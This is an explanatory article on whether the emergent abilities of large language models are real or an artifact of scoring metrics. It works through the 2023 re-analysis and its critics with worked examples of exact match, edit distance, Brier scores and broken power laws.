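# Do emergent abilities disappear under different metrics? The 2023 re-analysis and the evidence since

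## Emergent abilities and the metrics used to score language models

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller models lack and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from their results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the term this meaning and collected dozens of examples, from three-digit addition to exam questions in law and history. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these examples resulted from the way researchers had scored the models.

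### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a fixed list. The models trained for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token (the most likely one, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most tasks can be written as next-word prediction. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, 2022) uses translation as an example. If the prompt is an unfinished sentence beginning "The Swahili translation of", the model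 translates by predicting the next words.

The per-token probability is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the average negative logarithm of this probability over many tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the loss for that token is 2.30. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero. Lower loss is better, and even a small gain in probability lowers it slightly.

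Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and found that loss follows a power law. When training data are plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly (Nc/N)^0.076, where Nc is a constant. Each doubling of the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar laws held for the amount of training text and for compute, the arithmetic done in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model, extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found only small deviations.

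A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, which cannot happen, because nobody can predict every next word of human writing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted the losses of more than 400 models with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second term shrinks as parameters are added, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D increases. This is what people mean when they call loss predictable. But different experimental regimes can have different slopes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a theorem. Why cross-entropy should follow a power law at all remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

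### The claim of 2022

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, but people usually care about something narrower, such as whether the model can add. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that specific abilities can change very differently from loss as models grow. No GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got more than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Kaplan's formula gives a rough estimate of only an 18% drop in loss between those last two models.

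Ganguli and colleagues gave two more cases. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing earns 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google models that write computer programs solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Ganguli and colleagues explained informally that any one task is a small part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can improve quickly while overall performance improves slowly, just as one day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

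Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted it. They drew on results from the main model families of the time: GPT-3, Gopher, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Many of their tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic task, GPT-3 scored near zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling the letters of a word followed a similar pattern. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count 137 abilities in the full catalogue.

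Two of the researchers used their judgement to sort all 210 BIG-Bench tasks for that catalogue by hand, since any rule for what counts as "near-random" would also have been arbitrary. Forty tasks were too noisy or too odd to fit any category. Wei and colleagues also did not claim that an ability is tied to a particular model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

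The typical plot in this literature has one point per model, with the score on the vertical axis and scale, usually training compute, on the horizontal axis. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. Scores stay at chance level for several steps and then climb.

A logarithmic axis for model size is a sensible choice, since loss also improves by multiples of scale, but it affects how a curve looks. A score that grew in proportion to model size would look nearly flat on it and then rise steeply. In the addition results, accuracy rose by about one percentage point per billion parameters added between 6 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion between 13 and 175 billion. On an ordinary axis, the final stretch of the plot would therefore be less steep than the one before it, though the flat part below 6 billion would still be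 there. None of the eight GPT-3 models had between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see how accuracy changed between those sizes.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues identified two properties in descriptions of emergent abilities. An ability is sharp if it seems to go from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens. A performance curve that is flat and then steep suggests both properties, so they are easy to confuse.

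Abruptness and unpredictability can occur separately. A test score might leap at a scale that someone had correctly forecast from another measurement, or rise gradually along a path that no one expected. Loss follows a smooth curve, yet *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that forecasts from Hoffmann's formula get worse as the gap in compute widens between the small models and the large one being forecast.

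Under the 2022 definition, small models lack an emergent ability, so extrapolating from them cannot predict it. This is right if the score is the only thing to extrapolate, because scores that are all zero show no trend. Some other measurement of the same small models might still predict the ability.

In at least one case, informed people guessed wrong. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which meaning of a word is intended. Even at full size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on it in the one-shot setting (with a single worked example in the prompt). According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested a different design as the remedy. PaLM, built without those changes, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

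### Five ways to score an answer

Suppose a model adds 41,273 and 25,314 and writes 66,487 instead of the correct answer, 66,587. For simplicity, assume each digit is one token.

*Exact match* gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Here it gives 0, the same score as a completely unrelated answer would get.

*Token edit distance* is the smallest number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Here it is 1, and with five wrong digits it would be 5. A lower distance is better, and a wrong digit counts the same in the units place as in the ten-thousands place.

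Researchers calculate the *log-probability of the answer* by feeding the correct answer through the model and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each correct digit. The result doesn't depend on what the model wrote. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives the loss on that answer.

Three hypothetical models, each a little better than the last, assign a probability of 0.9 to every correct digit except the hundreds digit, where the main candidates are the correct 5 and an incorrect 4. Each model outputs the digit to which it assigns the highest probability.

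| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the correct 5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the wrong 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Answer written | 66,487 | 66,487 | 66,587 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token edit distance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the answer | −1.63 | −1.22 | −1.09 |

The improvement from A to B is larger than the one from B to C, but it shows up only in the log-probability. Exact match stays at 0 from A to B and rises to 1 at C.

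Token edit distance also changes only at the second step, because it depends on the digits written. It differs from exact match on answers with several mistakes. A model that goes from five wrong digits to one has cut its edit distance by four but still scores 0 on exact match. Averaged over many questions, edit distance is roughly proportional to the per-token error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues call exact match a nonlinear metric because it requires all five digits to be right at once.

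Multiple-choice questions are scored differently, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The GPT-3 researchers compared the likelihood of each option as a continuation of the question, usually per token so that long options were not at a disadvantage. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the usual calculation. Researchers take the probability of each option among all the model's possible outputs, divide it by the total for the listed options so that the shares add up to 1, and find the largest share.

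Suppose the question is which planet is nearest the Sun, and two models each give the four answer options a combined probability of one half.

| | Model D | Model E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share for Venus | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Share for Mercury (correct) | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Share for Mars | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Share for Earth | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.615 | 0.544 |
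| Log-probability of "Mercury" | −1.74 | −1.63 |

*Multiple-choice accuracy*, which BIG-Bench calls Multiple Choice Grade, is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 if not. Over a whole test, it is the fraction of questions the model gets right. The metric is discontinuous because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can flip the score when the correct option is nearly tied for the largest share. The score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. If model D had spread its remaining 0.65 evenly over the other three planets, its 0.35 for Mercury would have been the largest share and it would have scored 1.

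The *Brier score* is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. For model D that is 0.40² + 0.65² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.615. Giving four options equal probability would score 0.75, and a perfect answer would score 0. The Brier score and the log-probability are both continuous metrics, meaning that a small change in the probabilities changes the score only slightly.

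### Early evidence from log-probabilities

Three years before the 2023 re-analysis, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported the probabilities that GPT-3 models of increasing size gave to various numbers as the answer to 6 times 4. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and of 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. Exact match would have counted every stage before the last as a failure. The loss on the correct answer, however, improved smoothly with model size, even though the models seemed to pass through what the researchers called "phases of learning".

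The BIG-Bench paper (Srivastava et al., 2022) made the same point on a larger scale. It defined a measure, "breakthroughness", for tasks on which performance leapt at some model size. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper reported that these leaps disappeared under smoother metrics that allow partial credit. It also reported that the log-probability of the correct answer improved at sizes where accuracy had not yet changed.

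Wei and colleagues checked this on six of their own emergent tasks, using LaMDA. On all six, the small models' loss on the correct answers improved even while their scores stayed flat, which suggests they were learning something.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) argues that steady improvement in loss does not settle whether emergence comes from the choice of metric. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent where the scores began to rise, so something changed there even by the smooth measure. On three BIG-Bench tasks where several metrics could be compared, the jump appeared under all of them, including ones that give credit for partly correct text. Many of the emergent tasks were also multiple-choice, so partial credit for text does not apply to them. The improvement in loss also did not predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

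The evidence on partial credit is weaker than it seems, because a metric can give partial credit and still be nonlinear. Schaeffer and colleagues classify ROUGE-L-Sum, a common measure of text overlap, as nonlinear or discontinuous. Multiple-choice accuracy has the threshold described above, but the elbow is harder to attribute to the choice of metric.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues made the early remark about log-probabilities their main explanation. They proposed that the per-token error rate falls smoothly and predictably with scale, and that the jumps in performance come mainly from metrics that transform this rate nonlinearly or discontinuously. They also argued that, as a secondary cause, researchers used too few test questions to detect the rare successes of small models, so low ability looked like no ability.

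## The mathematical argument: how a metric can turn gradual improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues first imagined a family of models that improves smoothly with size, then calculated how it would score under different metrics.

### From loss to exact match

Suppose the loss of a model with N parameters follows a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative, so loss falls as N grows and equals 1 when N equals c. Loss can approach zero in this formula, unlike in the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to ordinary text. That is reasonable for addition, where the question fully determines the answer. The power law is only an illustration, and the argument works with any smooth, predictable fall in loss.

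Undoing the logarithm in the loss recovers the per-token probability:

p = e^(−loss)

Now give the models a task whose answer is L tokens long. If each token comes out right with probability p, independently of the others, then all L come out right with probability

exact match ≈ p^L

and the average number of wrong tokens, which approximates the token edit distance, is

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

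The true distance is a little higher, because a model can also write too many tokens or too few.

Take c as one billion, α as −0.3 and L as 5. Each tenfold increase in parameters then halves the loss, almost exactly.

| Parameters | Loss | Per-token probability | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
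| 10 billion | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while exact match barely changes between the first two rows and then climbs to 53%. On a test of 50 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero. Raising p by one percentage point removes 0.05 wrong tokens at any value of p, but it raises exact match by about 0.002 percentage points for the smallest model and about three percentage points for the largest.

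The rise is also predictable from the loss. Someone who had measured losses of 2 and 1 on the two smallest models, and assumed that loss would keep halving, could have forecast the 53% exact-match score. There was almost no trend to extrapolate in the exact-match scores of those two models.

In this model, longer answers shift the exact-match curve toward larger model sizes without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. Going from one-token to five-token answers shifts it by a factor of 5^(1/0.3), or about 214, in model size. The steepness of the curve depends on α. With α at −0.3, accuracy rises fairly gradually, by at most about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters.

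### Thresholds and missing model sizes

Multiple-choice accuracy needs a different explanation, since the model doesn't have to get several tokens right. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak offered the analogy of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as the typical jump approaches one metre. If the jumps vary by about 5 centimetres around their average, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle 2% of the time, and one who averages 110 clears it 98% of the time.

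On a question with two options, a model's answer counts as correct once it gives the correct option a probability above one half, so a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score grows in proportion to the logarithm of scale and the benchmark score changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the hidden score passes a fixed threshold.

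That explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark score averages over hundreds. The average jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same scale. Suppose that on each question, small models give one wrong option a higher probability than the correct one. The correct option's lead is its probability minus that of this wrong option. The table shows the accuracy of five successively better models, assuming that leads follow a bell curve across questions with a standard deviation of 2 or 20 percentage points.

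| Average lead of the correct option | −6 points | −3 points | 0 | +3 points | +6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, standard deviation 2 points | 0.1% | 7% | 50% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy, standard deviation 20 points | 38% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 62% |

The metric and the average improvement are the same in both rows, but the threshold produces a jump only when the questions are very similar.

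Most multiple-choice curves in the literature start at chance level, not near zero. Small models get a quarter of four-option questions right by luck, so the correct option's lead over the others is already positive on some questions and negative on the rest. Even a small general shift towards the correct options should therefore turn some wrong answers into right ones. The threshold alone doesn't explain a long flat stretch at chance, which suggests that the leads were hardly moving or that the test was too small to register the movement.

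Averaging can also create a flat stretch. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, on which models may improve at different times. If three models of increasing size score 80%, 60% and 80% on the easy half and 20%, 40% and 60% on the hard half, their overall scores are 50%, 50% and 70%. The overall score is flat and then rises, although the score on the hard half rises steadily.

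Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers had tested too few large models. At the time, outsiders could query four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. In the worked example, models of those sizes would score 0.1%, 1%, 6% and 35% on exact match. The last increase looks like a jump partly because model size grows 26-fold, compared with four- or fivefold in the earlier steps. A model with 34 billion parameters would have scored 18%. Leaving it out doesn't make the underlying curve steeper, but a reader of the plot can't tell whether the score rose gradually or suddenly.

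### Long answers and tasks with many steps

The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent and that every token has the same chance of being wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is not true, and in an appendix that a constant error rate is "empirically false". They kept both assumptions because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

When a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the chance of producing the whole correct answer is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, even if the tokens depend strongly on one another. Each probability must be calculated with the correct earlier tokens in place. Using a single p for every position and every question is an approximation, and it can be a poor one. If p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the average is 0.6, and the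 estimated exact-match score for five-token answers is 0.6^5, or 8%. The real score would be 30%, nearly all of it from the easier half.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as answers get longer. The study gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one operation many times: shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of quantum-mechanical operators. If the error rate per step were constant, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task analysed. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short strings, then collapsed at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

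Hou and colleagues infer that early steps affect later ones, but their data could also mean that a longer problem raises the error rate at every step, including the first.

Word problems show the same shortfall. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For chains of two and three such problems, multiplying the single-problem success rates predicts 68.5% and 56.8%, but the model scored 35.1% and 20.1%. Further training on single problems raised the single-problem score to 86.8%, which would imply 75% on pairs, but the score on pairs rose only to 37.1%.

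One cause is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length also reduced accuracy. The planted errors had little effect on models that write out their reasoning before answering.

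Ordinary prose may deviate in the opposite direction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest almost certain. If every token in a 100-token answer has a 1% error rate, the whole answer has a 37% chance of being correct. If ten key tokens have a 5% error rate and the rest are always correct, the chance is 60%. This need not conflict with the results of Hou and colleagues, because their tasks carry a risk of error at every position.

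Despite these departures, the metric can still turn gradual improvement into a jump. The 2023 argument compares models of different sizes on answers of a fixed length, and it requires exact match to be a steep function of something that improves smoothly. If accuracy falls even faster with length than p^L, the function is steeper than in the worked example. But because of these departures, we can't reliably calculate a large model's score on long answers from its error rate on short ones.

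Barak instead concluded from this multiplication that not all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step in a sequence to succeed. As the chance of success at each step rises, the chance that all k steps succeed rises much more sharply. The sharp rise therefore comes from the task itself, whether or not exact match is the best way to score it.

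Sinha and colleagues work out the consequence for the length of task that a model can finish. Under the simple assumptions, a model with step accuracy p completes a task of H steps with probability one half when

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, multiplies the feasible length by ten.

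Success on a task that requires several correct steps is also harder to predict when we don't know what the steps are. In the worked example, we know that the answer consists of five similar tokens. Barak points out that for a real task, we may not know how to break the problem into simpler parts, particularly before anyone has solved it. We could then forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute cannot.

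### Does loss on the task itself fall smoothly?

The argument also depends on p improving gradually on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as support, but most of those laws describe average loss over large amounts of text, and performance on a single task may not follow the average trend.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition suggest that loss on a particular task can fall much faster with scale than loss on average text. In the 2023 model, exact match is e^(−L × loss), so for accuracy to rise from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, the total loss over a correct answer must have fallen elevenfold, from about 2.5 to 0.22. That requires a scaling exponent α of about −0.93, compared with −0.076 for average text.

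A power law with α at −0.93 fits the rest of the evidence well enough. It implies a score of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, and the models below that size stayed at or below 1%. So a smooth improvement in p could have produced the most famous jump in the literature. But p would have to improve far faster than the scaling law for ordinary text predicts, and the metric can't explain that speed. Three data points also can't show that the fall was smooth between them. On some other tasks, Wei and colleagues found with LaMDA that the loss curve for correct answers bent at the scale where the scores began to rise.

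### Broken power laws

Two rival accounts, both published around the same time, treat some of these changes as real. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose that performance follows several power laws in succession. A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. A broken power law is a chain of straight segments, each joined to the next by a bend that may be gentle or tight. For an error rate that starts flat, has a single break and eventually approaches zero, their formula reduces to

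error = b × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−s·f)

where x is scale, b is the error at the start, d is the scale at which the break comes, s is the steepness after it, and f sets how gentle the bend is. A small f means a sharp break.

The smaller f is, the less warning there is before the break. When s is 1, the error of a model at half the scale of the break has already fallen by a third if f is 1, but by only about a hundredth of one percent if f is 0.1. No realistic test would detect the smaller drop.

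Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem on four-digit addition. They trained small networks on between 144 and 1,008 examples, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The curve broke at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only by including runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points from about 415 upwards. They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the largest model tested.

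With enough segments the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. Extrapolation is a better test, and on that test the formula beat four simpler ones, giving the best forecast on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image-classification tasks. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out, though, that a single best-fitting curve doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

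A break in a score is also consistent with the metric explanation. In the worked example, the exact-match error falls from 99.995% to 99.3%, 92%, 72% and then 47%. A broken power law would describe this flat segment and the drop after it well, even though the underlying loss follows one unbroken power law. Only a break in the loss itself is evidence against a purely metric-based explanation. Caballero and colleagues found such a case when they plotted loss on held-out addition problems against the number of training steps and needed a curve with two breaks to describe it.

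### Skills learned in discrete units

A broken power law describes a bend but doesn't explain it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest a cause in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta, such as a fact, a small algorithm or a rule for continuing a list. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. In their model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks have room for more of them.

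Average loss falls smoothly if the usefulness of the quanta follows a power law. Suppose the quanta are ranked by how often they help to predict a token, and the frequency of number k is proportional to k^−(a+1) for some positive constant a. A network that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on tokens that require the others, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to n^−a. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss is a power law in model size. When a is 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the excess loss by a factor of 2.5. The curve looks smooth because each sudden gain is a tiny part of the total.

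Michaud and colleagues built an artificial example to show that this can happen. They created 500 small tasks, which appeared in training with power-law frequencies. Each task was to say whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Overall loss fell as a power law with both network size and the amount of data. On each task, networks below a certain scale learned nothing and networks above it solved the task. These were jumps in loss, a continuous metric, so changing the metric would not have removed them.

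The pattern was less clear in real language models. The researchers measured the loss of Pythia models, an openly released family, on about 10 million tokens of text. Loss dropped abruptly at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. The researchers interpret the gradual cases as tokens that depend on many quanta. They admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and call the assumption that everything is discrete probably their riskiest. They also didn't repeat the training runs with different seeds, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later reported that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

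Even if it is only a possibility, the quantization model weakens one part of the 2023 argument. Average loss can fall smoothly while performance on every individual task changes suddenly, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against sudden changes. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that one could forecast a new ability by estimating how often the skill behind it would help to predict the training text. If that worked, people could predict the change even though it was real and abrupt.

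Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation shows that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they do not claim that large language models can have no emergent abilities. They accept that some abilities may appear abruptly, while others only appear to because of the metric. Both causes can affect the same task. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model that gradually learns several prerequisites and then combines them into a new internal procedure, while a pass/fail benchmark detects only the last step. A plot of accuracy against scale would look much the same in all these cases, so distinguishing them requires other measurements of the same models, starting with a second way of scoring the same answers.

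## The 2023 experiments: the same outputs scored in different ways

Schaeffer and colleagues kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the metric, testing GPT-3 on arithmetic and LaMDA on multiple-choice questions. They reasoned that if a jump in performance disappeared, it must have come from the scoring. They also surveyed the metrics behind the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. Finally, they reversed the procedure, choosing metrics that would make the performance of ordinary image networks appear to jump. Their paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS 2023.

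### GPT-3 on arithmetic

OpenAI let outsiders query GPT-3, so the researchers could collect new answers. They used the four available models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, which range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. (InstructGPT is GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.) Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. The researchers collected answers at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random.

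They expected token edit distance to improve smoothly on the tasks where exact match jumped. They also expected answer length to affect the two metrics differently. Exact match should fall roughly geometrically as answers get longer, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length. (A further prediction, that small models would get some answers right on a larger test, concerned the number of questions and not the metric.)

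The results agreed with these predictions. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy followed the familiar pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as models grew. When the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length.

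Both curves came from the same answers, so only the metric can explain the difference between them. Among the smaller models, the number of correct digits rose with size, but exact match did not show this improvement.

It is harder to tell from four models whether the improvement was smooth. In the worked example with five-digit answers, models of these sizes would get 3.7, 3.0, 2.2 and 1.0 digits wrong on average. Those averages fit a steady decline, but they would be the same if the number of wrong digits stayed at 2.2 up to 100 billion parameters and then dropped suddenly to 1.0. The experiment had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the range where exact match rose steeply. This gap weakens the claims of a smooth improvement and of a jump equally.

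Berti and colleagues also find the published curves less regular than the description suggests, citing edit distance for multiplication answers of length 1, 3 and 4 and for addition answers of length 4 and 5. These include the long answers on which exact match had jumped. They add that Schaeffer and colleagues say the data "qualitatively" match the mathematical model but give no error bounds or statistical tests. They also object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a single wrong token can put a sum out by 7,000. This is a reason to doubt that the metric measures skill at addition, but it doesn't affect the finding that the models' digits became more accurate before exact match improved.

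The comparison of answer lengths is also limited because longer products come from larger factors, so the problems with longer answers may be harder. A fall in accuracy with length could therefore reflect both the metric and the difficulty of the problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues also call the improvement predictable, but they did not fit a curve to the three smaller models and use it to forecast the largest model's score. The experiment is evidence about how sharply scores rise with model size, but it doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted that score.

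### LaMDA on multiple-choice questions

Edit distance makes no sense for multiple-choice questions, so the second experiment compared multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score. Outsiders couldn't query LaMDA, but BIG-Bench had published its outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues found tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and when they plotted the Brier score for the same tasks, the jumps disappeared.

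LaMDA is better than GPT-3 for studying the shape of a scaling curve. Wei and colleagues list 13 sizes, from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, including models of 29 and 69 billion near the top. However, the experiment covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, didn't look emergent even under multiple-choice accuracy. Wei and colleagues list that task as emergent, so people looking at similar curves can disagree about which ones jump.

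A more serious difficulty is that the Brier score can improve even when a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model guesses at random between two options and always gives its guess a probability of 0.9. It is right half the time, and its average Brier score is 0.82. A second model also guesses at random but gives its guess a probability of 0.6. It is right just as often, but its average score is 0.52, which is much better because the model is less overconfident.

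Evidence suggests that something like this happened with LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues tracked the probabilities of both the correct and wrong options. As the models grew, the loss fell on both. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, which removes the very low values that dominate an average of logarithms. The losses on the correct and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially over the same range.

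In the earlier finding, small models' loss on correct answers improved while their accuracy stayed flat. On these multiple-choice tasks, part of that improvement came from changes in confidence, and the ability to tell right from wrong answers appeared later. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy. Still, a smooth Brier curve doesn't by itself show that a model was gradually learning to choose the right answer. The LaMDA experiment didn't distinguish such learning from changes in confidence.

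### A score for emergence

For most model families, the researchers had access to neither the models nor their outputs, so they used the published BIG-Bench results to check which metrics the claimed emergent abilities appeared under. They argued that if the abilities were real, a task should show emergence under every reasonable metric, but if the emergence came from the scoring, it should appear mainly under nonlinear and discontinuous metrics.

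To find possible cases automatically, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench paper. List a family's models from smallest to largest and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

emergence score = sign × (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score, and negative otherwise. The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores, and the denominator is the size of a typical step in score from one model to the next. A high value means one or two steps account for most of the improvement.

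This is the idea behind breakthroughness, a BIG-Bench measure. A companion measure, linearity, is high for tasks on which performance improves steadily with scale. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) report in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that the tasks with high linearity included answering factual questions from Wikidata, while modified arithmetic had high breakthroughness.

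The formula behaves oddly in some cases. Here are four hypothetical families of six models each:

| Scores from smallest to largest model (%) | Emergence score |
| --- | --- |
| 25, 32, 39, 46, 53, 60 | 5 |
| 25, 26, 24, 25, 27, 60 | 18 |
| 25.0, 25.1, 24.9, 25.0, 25.2, 60 | 176 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 35 | undefined (division by zero) |

The second and third families make the same jump, from about 25% to 60%, but their emergence scores differ tenfold because the small models' results fluctuate by different amounts. On a test of 100 four-option questions, luck alone moves a guessing model's score by about 4 points, so fluctuations like those in the second row are normal. The flat stretch in the last row has no fluctuation, which often happens with exact match because models that can't do a task tend to score exactly zero. The formula therefore tends to give higher emergence scores to exact match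 than to metrics with a noisier flat stretch, regardless of how the underlying ability changes.

Berti and colleagues report that the 2023 analysis counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. They consider this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. They give the example of a model family scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the emergence score is 8.5.

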